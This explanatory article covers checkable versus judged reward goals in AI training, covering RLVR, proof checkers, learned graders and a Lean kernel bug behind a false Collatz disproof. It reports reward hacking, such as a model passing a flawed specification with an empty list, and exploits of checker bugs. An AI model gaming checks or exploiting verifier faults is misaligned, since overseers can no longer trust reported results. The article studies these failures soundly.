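# Choosing AI goals that a machine can check: what is gained and what is lost

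## Goals a machine can check and goals it must judge

Anyone who builds an AI system has to define success in a form a computer can use. One way is to write a condition that a program can check by fixed rules, such as whether a proof passes a proof checker or whether code returns the right answers on a hundred test inputs. Another is to have a person, or a model trained to imitate human judgments, decide whether an explanation is clear or a reply would help a customer. Checkable goals are harder to satisfy falsely, but they miss any quality that the rules don't cover. Judgment can take in qualities that nobody knows how to write down as rules, but a system optimized to score well can often find outputs that score highly without having those qualities.

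*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) represents a goal as a reward function, r: O → ℝ, which assigns a number to every outcome in a set O. An outcome can be a single output, such as a proof, or a whole course of events, such as an hour of driving. A checkable goal is a narrower kind of goal, a function g: O → {pass, fail} that a program can compute by fixed rules, without a trained model. The condition that g tests is a predicate, which every outcome either meets or fails. The exact written statement of the condition is the specification, and the program that decides whether an outcome meets it is the checker. A learned grader is a trained model that stands in for human judgement and returns a score, such as 7.3 out of 10. The score comes from the model's numerical parameters, not from any rule a person could read.

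Whether a goal is checked or judged depends on how the verdict is produced, not on the form it takes. A language model that answers "correct" or "incorrect" is still a learned grader, because its training determines the answer. A program that reports what share of the tests a piece of code passes returns a number, but it follows fixed rules, and the designer can turn that number into a checkable goal by setting a threshold. The literature often fails to make this distinction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), for example, uses "verifier" both for programs that compare an answer with a key, run code or check a proof, and for language models acting as judges, though only the language models are learned graders.

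### Training on a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a procedure assigns the output a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Nobody has to show the system a correct output, so the method can find solutions its designers did not know. It also means that only the reward distinguishes good outputs from bad ones during training.

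The reward can come from a learned grader. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which developers collect people's preferences between answers, train a reward model on them, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. The method was developed for problems that are hard to specify. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, for a version in which a checker computes the reward instead of a reward model. In *Tulu 3*, this verifiable reward is v(x, y) = 10 if the answer y to the prompt x is correct, and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average of v(x, y) minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour. For school mathematics problems, the checker extracts the final number from the answer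 and compares it with the key.

A common variant samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose two of eight answers to a question pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets a push of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The calculation ignores whether an accepted answer deserved to pass, so the procedure amplifies whatever the checker accepts, as Gupta and Joshi note.

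*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, gives reasons to prefer a checker wherever one is available. A program gives the same answer the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and isn't swayed by flattery. Its designers can also work out in advance what the reward pushes the system towards. The book recommends making a task verifiable if at all possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness is mostly hard to verify this way.

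### An exact goal can still be the wrong one

Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes this specification: "The output list is sorted," which means that a[i] ≤ a[i+1] for every position i except the last. The condition is precise, and a checker can test it in one pass along the list. But a useless program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list also meets the condition, because an empty list has no neighbouring items in the wrong order. One can even prove mathematically that the program meets it on every possible input. The checker and the proof are both correct, but the programmer wrote down a different condition from the one intended.

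The fix is to add "and contains exactly the input's items". *Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of a technique for proving programs correct, requires the output to have the same elements as the input, each occurring the same number of times. Without the requirement on the number of times, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses the same two conditions, order and matching items, and its correctness proof has one part for each. For a list of plain numbers, only one output now passes. The specification still doesn't cover speed or memory. If the items are customer records sorted by surname, it also doesn't determine which of two customers called Smith comes first.

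*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives a specification whose author meant "sort this list and remove duplicates". It required that an item x be in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. A language model returned the empty list with a proof, and the proof checker accepted it. The empty list meets the condition because no x is in the result and no x occurs once in it, so the two sides agree for every x. Any sorted, duplicate-free selection from the input would also have passed, because the author made membership of the result depend on a count in the result itself.

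### False acceptance, false rejection and reward hacking

A false acceptance occurs when an outcome passes the check but isn't what the designer intended, and a false rejection occurs when an intended outcome fails the check. For example, a checker that compares text character by character falsely rejects "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) calls the condition on a program's output precise when it accepts every intended output and rejects every unintended one. It is easy to write a condition that errs in either direction. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a specification that should have required pairs of numbers with no common factor. The model that wrote it required only that the two numbers not both be even, which lets through 3 and 6. Another specification in the same work was so elaborate that it rejected correct solutions.

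When a checker's errors are random, they reduce the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers during training. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a right one 0.8, so the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. In general, the difference is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the rate of false acceptance and ρ⁻ the rate of false rejection. At zero the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer. If a checker accepts any answer containing a certain word, the system can learn to write that word, so the error rate measured before training does not predict the rate afterwards.

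Reward hacking is scoring well on the stated goal in a way its designers did not want. It does not require intent to deceive. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot, rewarded for the dust it collects, that tips dirt onto the floor and sweeps it up again. The paper distinguishes reward hacking from plain false acceptance, in which a fault happens to slip past the tests. The fault becomes reward hacking when the search for a higher score selects the faulty behaviour because the goal omitted something.

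*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record cannot, in general, reveal whether a checker is accepting wrong answers. Two cases can share a checker but differ in whether all the accepted answers are right. The checker returns the same verdicts in both, so the system receives the same rewards and learns the same things, and the logs have the same statistical distribution. No monitor that reads only those logs can tell the cases apart, however complete the logs are. The information has to come from outside, for instance from people who audit a sample of accepted answers. A designer who discovers a loophole can usually patch it, but as Marklund and colleagues put it, nobody can list all the possible failures in advance.

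### Certificates

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, and others become easy to check once the finder supplies the right evidence, called a certificate. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates this with the greatest common divisor of two numbers a and b. Along with its answer g, the algorithm returns two integers s and t such that g = s·a + t·b. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18 and the certificate is 4 and −5. A checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore divides 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The check requires no search for divisors and does not depend on how the algorithm found its answer.

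A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. Finding one may take years and may require a new idea, but a program can check it mechanically by confirming that each step follows from what came earlier by one of a fixed list of rules. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a small core program called the kernel does this. A neural network that nobody understands or trusts can therefore be used to find proofs, because a bad proof fails the check whoever produced it.

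Not every goal offers this advantage. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, contrasts sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, with a proposed diet, which is quick to state but takes years to test. Preparation can make a task easier to check, as when a teacher writes an answer key. Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and lists five properties that make a task verifiable: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checks, many checks at once, a tight correlation between the check and real quality, and a way to rank solutions by degree. A pass-or-fail goal can't rank solutions to a single problem by degree, though averaging over many problems partly makes up for this. The first sorting specification is fast to check, but it fails because passing the check does not correlate tightly with real quality.

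### Three links that can break

A passed check means that the designer got what they wanted only if three links hold, and each can fail on its own.

A goal can go wrong when someone translates an intention into a formal statement, as "the output list is sorted" did. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal one it translates, and no proof about a program can establish that its specification is faithful. *claimcheck* (2026) explains that a verifier works only from the specification and never receives the original request. The translation is also difficult because people can often judge a concrete result more easily than they can state the rule they judge by, and they realize they want some things only after seeing a result that lacks them.

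The next link is between the statement and the checker. The repaired sorting specification covers every possible list, but a checker that tries only twenty lists will pass a program that sorts those twenty correctly and fails on another. The checker can also have a bug. A formal proof covers every list, provided that the trusted base is sound. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the check to be valid.

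The last link is between the formal model and the real world, which the model can misdescribe. A proof about a sorting program may treat numbers as unlimited in size, while the computer running the program stores them in a fixed number of bits. Krentsel and colleagues mention proofs that data will survive a crash, which rest on false assumptions about how the storage device writes data. Pure mathematics has an advantage over software and robotics here, because a theorem about whole numbers doesn't depend on a description of a machine or a road.

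Krentsel and colleagues argue that proof can in principle close the middle link, but that nobody can generally certify the other two as closed in an open and changing world. Adding detail to a model of the world leaves open whether the larger model is right. They make an exception for a small, bounded case, a circuit that must add two 8-bit numbers and return the result modulo 256. The intention is one formula and the model covers all 65,536 pairs of inputs, so both outer links can be closed, but only for that property. Heat and power consumption would need their own statements and models. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) divides the work similarly for software written by AI. Verification can show that a program conforms to its specification, but people have to approve the specification, and the model has to be corrected using evidence from the running system.

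### Where a learned grader is weak

A designer who uses a learned grader does not have to write a specification, but must still convey the intention through labelled examples. These can convey it badly. If the people who labelled the examples tended to prefer long answers, the grader will probably give longer answers higher scores.

Even examples without errors do not fully determine the goal. Krentsel and colleagues observe that a model of people's judgements could match every judgement on record and still diverge from people on new cases, because many different rules fit the same finite set of examples. Those rules can give different answers on inputs unlike the training data. Reinforcement learning tends to produce such inputs, since the system's outputs drift away from those the labellers saw as it trains. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) states that training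 against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's scores but may not keep raising quality as people would judge it. A checker can have loopholes too, but its rules are open to inspection, so a designer who finds a loophole can change the line of code responsible.

### Three uses of a checkable goal

The same predicate can serve in three different roles, and the cost of an error depends on the role.

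When a checker provides the training reward, it scores huge numbers of attempts, and training reinforces whatever passes. Training can therefore turn a loophole that one attempt in a thousand hits by accident into the system's usual behavior. False rejections do less harm if they are random, since they mostly slow learning. The system must also be able to meet the goal sometimes, because if it never passes, it has nothing to learn from.

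A checker used as an acceptance test decides whether to accept a finished piece of work. The goal can be one that the system almost never meets, because one valid proof in ten thousand attempts is enough. A false acceptance lets through one bad item but does not train the system to make more. That protection weakens if the system sees the verdict and tries again until it passes, because the test then steers the search much as a reward would. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend that the final evaluation use inputs withheld from the system during development.

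As a constraint on behaviour, the predicate applies to everything a system does while it runs, such as a requirement that a robot never enter the loading bay while a person is in it. Engineers often write such conditions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is always or eventually true. A constraint does not give the system a purpose, so a car that stays in the garage satisfies every rule about following distance. Designers can try to prove in advance that the system will never break the constraint, or they can use a monitor to check it while the system runs. A monitor detects a breach only when it happens or is about to happen, so it limits harm only if each alarm triggers a prepared response, such as stopping the machine or handing control to a simpler backup.

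## Mathematics graded by answer, by proof checker and by learned grader

Developers have trained AI systems on similar mathematics problems in three ways, which allows a fairly direct comparison of checked and judged goals. A program can compare the system's final answer with a known one, a proof checker can test whether a formal proof is valid, or a learned grader can score a proof written in ordinary language. The first two goals are checkable, but each covers only part of what a mathematician usually wants, a correct argument that other people can follow.

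### Matching a known answer

Answer matching works well on contests whose problems end in a number. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year it took language models from poor results to near-perfect scores on contests such as AIME, an American exam with whole-number answers. The paper also points out that a model can reach the right number through a flawed argument and get the same reward as for a sound one.

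Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, studied what a model learns from such a reward, using two puzzles with well-known solution methods. Activity scheduling asks for the largest set of activities that don't overlap. The standard method sorts the activities by finishing time, then goes down the list and keeps each activity that starts no earlier than the last kept one ended. On one of their examples, with five activities, it works like this:

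| Activity, by finishing time | Hours | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 04:48 to 06:14 | Yes |
| 1 | 06:09 to 07:24 | No, it starts before activity 5 ends |
| 2 | 07:13 to 08:23 | Yes |
| 3 | 07:29 to 09:28 | No, it starts before activity 2 ends |
| 4 | 08:24 to 10:18 | Yes |

That leaves 5, 2 and 4, so the answer is 3. In the other puzzle, the longest increasing subsequence, the task is to find the length of the longest series of numbers that rises in list order, with gaps allowed. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that series is 335, 452, 606, so the answer is again 3.

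Every puzzle in the data had exactly one best selection, so Alam and Rastogi could reward the model for the number alone and then test whether it could also name the items. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on lists of lengths it had not trained on. For each puzzle, they took the most common of the model's 256 answers.

On scheduling, this reward raised the share of correct numbers from about 24% to 68% and the share of exactly correct schedules from 0.4% to 34%, so the model had learned something about scheduling. On increasing subsequences, the numbers also improved, but the model remained poor at naming the items. Within a few training updates, it stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only a short final answer, because the reward depended only on that answer.

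When a stricter reward required the exact selection, correct schedules rose from 34% to 72% and correct subsequences from about 8% to 42%. Even so, the method the model wrote down did not reliably produce its answers. Its scheduling solutions often began with a list that looked sorted by finishing time, but the order was exactly right only about 2% of the time. Alam and Rastogi then rewarded only a correct sort. Accuracy fell to almost zero because the model submitted the whole sorted list as its schedule, including items that overlapped. After 30 updates on this reward, switching to the answer reward no longer improved the model's answers, even on the training puzzles.

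Alam and Rastogi conclude that verifiable rewards often reinforce superficial heuristics. As further evidence, they show that a statistical model using features of the list, such as its length and how often it rises, can predict about 74% of the variation in the trained model's subsequence answers and none of the variation in the untrained model's. This is weaker evidence than the failure to name the items, because some of the features came from patience sorting, a correct way to solve the puzzle, and a model that solved it properly would probably give predictable answers too. The study also covers only two puzzles and mainly one small model. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) is more hopeful. It uses synthetic tasks that reveal which strategy a model follows, and explains, in terms of the information in each reasoning step, how training on verifiable rewards can come to favour strategies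 that carry over to new problems.

### AlphaProof and acceptance by a proof checker

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, which rules out lucky answers. It also allows training on problems that require a proof rather than a final answer. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind trained to find proofs in Lean.

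Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of problems, and people had written far fewer in Lean than in ordinary language. The team therefore adapted Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problem statements into Lean, starting from about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. The translator turned roughly 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. Many of these statements probably did not match the meaning of the original problems. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right on its first try, including 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement.

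An unfaithful statement can still be a good exercise, because the aim of training is to get better at proving things in Lean. Suppose the original problem is to prove that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, and the translation drops "greater than 2". The Lean statement is false, because 2 is prime and even, but AlphaProof can practise by disproving it. During training, the system chooses at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement, and the kernel checks the result either way. The same mistranslation would matter a great deal in an acceptance test, because people would believe that the system had settled the original problem.

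AlphaProof builds a proof out of tactics, which are short commands that change what remains to be proved. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes the current state of the proof as input, generates possible tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained it on code and mathematical text and then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The system searches a tree of partial proofs. It picks a promising branch, uses the network to generate tactics, runs them in Lean, discards those that Lean rejects and updates its estimates for the branch. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the system has to prove all of them, so the search favours the part that looks hardest.

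Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so a 12-step proof scores −12 and shorter proofs score better. When the goal splits, only the longest branch counts. If one part takes 3 steps and the other 8, the score from that point is −8, not −11, which encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty. Lean checks correctness separately, and the network learns only from the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts. The reward therefore favours shorter valid proofs and does not measure whether people can understand them.

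AlphaProof can continue training when it is given a hard problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original, with the same procedure as before. This is possible because Lean can check a proof of a variant even if nobody has ever solved that variant. On past Olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes of search on one of Google's TPU chips and 44% with twelve hours. It solved 58% with the extra training, which used an average of 500 chip-days per problem.

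The team tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to state that their attempts on the first day failed. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved about 99% of the wrong ones on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on a third. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants had solved, but it solved neither combinatorics problem. Each proof came after two to three days of extra training, far longer than contestants get. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was worth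 a silver medal, one point short of gold.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and a learned grader of proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes its proofs in ordinary language and trains against a learned grader. Making the grader accurate enough is the hard part. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had a language model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The team then trained the grader, a model called the proof verifier, to list the faults in a proof and give it a score. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematician's.

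Under that formula, a verifier given a flawed proof could earn the full reward by predicting the right score and inventing faults to justify it. To prevent this, the team trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's criticisms. It judges whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score, and its rating multiplies the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The evidence that the criticisms improved therefore depends on how reliable the meta-verifier is.

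The model that writes proofs trains against the verifier's score, and it must also assess its own work. For an output in the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (assessment score)

The assessment score is high if the model's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier rates the model's criticisms as accurate. A model that produces a worthless proof gets 0.24 if it describes the faults accurately and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

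As the proofs improve, their remaining errors become harder to spot, so the team kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. In the last two rounds, models did all the labelling. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed any faults it reported. A proof was labelled correct if the meta-verifier confirmed none of them. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

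On the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and examines each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passes all 64 examinations. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from China's 2024 national Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

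People did the final grading, so these results can't just reflect the system learning to score well with its own grader. For every fully solved problem, the proof had also passed all 64 examinations, and for the others the system usually identified the real faults in its proofs. That is encouraging, but it covers only 24 contest problems. The 64 examinations also aren't independent. If each had a separate 50% chance of missing a fault, all 64 would miss it less than once in 10 billion billion cases, but they can all miss a fault of a kind the model doesn't recognise.

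### What each goal covers, costs and lets through

| | Answer matching | Proof checker | Learned grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics covered | Problems with a short, known answer | Whatever people can state in the formal language and its libraries | Anything people can write a proof about |
| Cost | Almost nothing per check | A cheap check, but statement and proof must be in formal code | Many runs of a large model per proof |
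| Typical error | A right answer from wrong reasoning | A valid proof of an unfaithful statement | A flaw that the grader overlooks |
| What a reader gets | An answer | A guarantee, often in code that is hard to read | An explanation without a guarantee |

How much mathematics a proof checker can cover depends on its libraries. In 2024 Mathlib lacked so much of school geometry, including the theory of incircles, that AlphaProof's team could not state many Olympiad problems in it. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that by November 2026 Mathlib had more than two million lines and covered most undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate mathematics. For a topic outside the library, a person or a model must first formalise the definitions.

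The main difficulty with a formal proof is writing it. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's models on the same 60 Olympiad-style problems in ordinary language and in Lean. Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in ordinary language and graded by human experts, scored 55% on the easier half and 18% on the harder half. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, solved only 20% and 3% in Lean, even with 128 attempts at each problem. Giving it a correct ordinary-language proof to translate changed neither figure. The models and the scoring differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the translation result suggests that the obstacle is writing Lean rather than finding the mathematics.

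The LEAP system narrows the gap by letting the model plan in ordinary language. The model writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it using the error messages. If that fails, it drafts a plan with smaller intermediate results and uses Lean to confirm that these would imply the theorem. It then works on each result in the same way. A learned grader reviews whether the smaller problems are really easier, since Lean will accept a plan even if they aren't. With LEAP, the same Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 83% of the easier half and 57% of the harder half. It also solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean, where one-shot attempts had solved none. The learned grader only steers the search, so its mistakes waste time but can't get a false proof accepted.

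Reviewers also have to look for different errors under each goal. In a written proof, the mistake could be anywhere in the argument. When the proof is formal, the kernel checks the argument, so a reviewer can concentrate on the statement and its definitions. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that a proof checker can't establish that a result is new or significant. It also discusses FormalAlign, a learned grader that scores how well a formal statement matches its informal original. FormalAlign can reduce the work of reviewing, but it can't establish that the two statements mean the same thing.

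A written proof is usually easier to learn from than a formal one. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised two research papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean versions of three of its results ran to 8,513, 3,988 and 14,592 lines, the last covering two problems. Few people would choose to learn an argument from such a file. DeepSeekMath-V2 is instructed to write proofs that are easy to follow, and its scoring rules penalise omitted details. Mathematicians can learn from these proofs and reuse their ideas, provided they are willing to check them.

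### Searching in prose and formalising afterwards

By 2026 many of the strongest results came from systems that searched in natural language. Google DeepMind had used Lean for its Olympiad silver medal in 2024. Shao and colleagues note that its Deep Think system reached the gold standard a year later using only natural language. Google and OpenAI both scored 35 out of 42 that year. In July 2026 a language model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI system to achieve a perfect score (Chen 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

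In research mathematics, formalisation often comes as a separate stage after discovery. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of its solution, in which AI agents took about 88 hours to find the argument and another model then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on hundreds of other open problems. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and OpenAI will release more Lean versions as they become available.

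*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined that release four days later. The release covered 372 problems, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. If OpenAI had required a complete Lean proof for every result, it would have held back more than half of the release. Publishing written proofs first makes results available sooner, but leaves other people to find some of the mistakes.

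Some successful systems do use Lean during the search. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write Lean proofs and revise them after each check. The best agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. A simpler agent, which alternated between a language model and Lean, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. LEAP later solved those nine too. This approach is attractive for open problems because they have no answer key and few people are qualified to judge a long argument. These accounts describe how systems find proofs, but they don't establish which rewards the leading laboratories now use in training.

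Formalising a proof after it was written became much more attractive once AI could do most of the formalising. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, referees spent four years on the proof and would say only that they were 99% certain. A formal verification then took about a decade, as Kung and colleagues recount. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, dates the change to the summer of 2026. In May, Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that it had worked. By November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. Mathematicians' existing work is now checked in the same way. The company Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers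 while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages.

Individual mathematicians can use Lean too. Taylor and a colleague formalised two of their papers within a month of starting in early 2026, and Taylor now uses formalised results as checkpoints, so that a mistake in one part of a long paper doesn't invalidate the rest. A language model writes the Lean code, and a person checks that the definitions and theorem statements are the intended ones. Taylor found about ten hours of classes enough preparation for this check. Somebody still has to do it, and when Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's October release, nobody had yet confirmed that its Lean statements matched the original problems.

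## The false Collatz disproof and the Riemann hypothesis: whether the checker can be trusted

Anyone who accepts a theorem because Lean accepted its proof is relying on a program instead of a referee. Programs have bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. In July, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and a second checker. Lean's developers then changed a good deal about how people check a proof. Four months after the false disproof, the same kind of checking convinced mathematicians within a day that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, although nobody had read it.

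### What the kernel does

Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof as an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair (p, q), where p proves A and q proves B, and returns (q, p). The kernel works out the type of each part and accepts the proof because the returned pair has the type "B and A". If the function returned (p, q), its type would not match the statement and the kernel would reject it.

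People rarely write such expressions in full. They write tactics and other shortcuts, which the elaborator, a part of Lean much larger than the kernel, turns into complete expressions. Users can also extend Lean with their own programs that build proofs, a practice called metaprogramming. All of this code can have bugs without Lean accepting a false theorem, because the kernel checks the finished expression from scratch. The same rules apply to a proof of 17 million lines as to one of three lines, so a small kernel that applies them correctly is enough to check both.

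A Lean proof can also depend on code outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a fault in such code. Lean offers a shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the result as fact. The company found a text-slicing function that, for a slice at an enormous position, returned empty text by its logical definition but the entire original text when compiled. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, which allowed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and this list included, besides the three standard axioms, one that stood for trust in the compiler. Anyone who read the list would have known to be suspicious.

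A bug in the kernel itself leaves no such trace. If the bug makes the kernel accept a proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can have no valid proof, anyone can use that proof to derive any theorem.

### The false disproof

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception.

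On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in the programming language Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False, which showed that the argument had nothing to do with Collatz. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

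The disproof depended on two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in an older version of nanoda. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for types that refer to themselves, such as a tree defined as a node with a list of smaller trees. For some of these definitions, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, and in certain cases this process dropped part of the original definition, so the kernel never checked that part. Nanoda did check it, but the older version failed to verify a type name in another kind of expression. The disproof put an expression that the old nanoda would wrongly accept into the part that the kernel skipped.

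Bailey's checker was fixed a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the kernel bug had only just become available.

The faulty definition could reach the kernel only through metaprogramming, because Lean's ordinary front end would have caught it. Some people therefore proposed restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can also bypass the front end by writing compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory. The kernel itself has to reject bad input, whatever produced it.

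After the fix, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search found more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught every one.

### Whether a second checker helps

Discussing the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who developed the older proof assistant Isabelle, writes that he knows of no instance in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. To allow independent checking, Lean has to store complete proofs, which take up a great deal of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't start either.

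Paulson would rather have a smaller kernel. In a design Robin Milner devised half a century ago, only one protected module can create theorems, by applying basic rules, so the system doesn't need to keep the proofs. Isabelle's developers also built self-referring types and recursive functions from simpler principles, outside the kernel. That took a lot of tedious work, but mistakes in those constructions can't produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for such types, and that is where the Collatz bug was. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have very small kernels.

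De Moura's report came out two days after Paulson's post and weakens Paulson's argument about second checkers. In the later search, nanoda rejected bad proofs that Lean's kernel would have accepted, so the two programs' mistakes were mostly different. An up-to-date nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz disproof. Paulson's historical claim can still be true, since these bugs were found by a deliberate search, not in false theorems that people had already accepted. The search targeted only Lean's kernel. Searching for proofs that both programs wrongly accept would be a harder test of the second checker, and the Collatz disproof shows that such proofs can exist.

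The value of a second checker depends on how it was made. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied the kernel's method for these types. Nanoda was more useful because it handled them differently.

### Checking the checker

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the developers' response. They encouraged more people to write checkers, and a public test site now has 36 of them. They also began simplifying Lean's logic so that checkers would be easier to write. But Breitner thought the real remedy was a verified checker, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

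Breitner first tried a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. The resulting program, con-leche, instead has a single proof that covers all its possible runs. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The idea is to interpret every Lean type as a set and every expression as a member of its type's set. False corresponds to the empty set. A proof of False would have to be a member of that set, so con-leche can't accept one.

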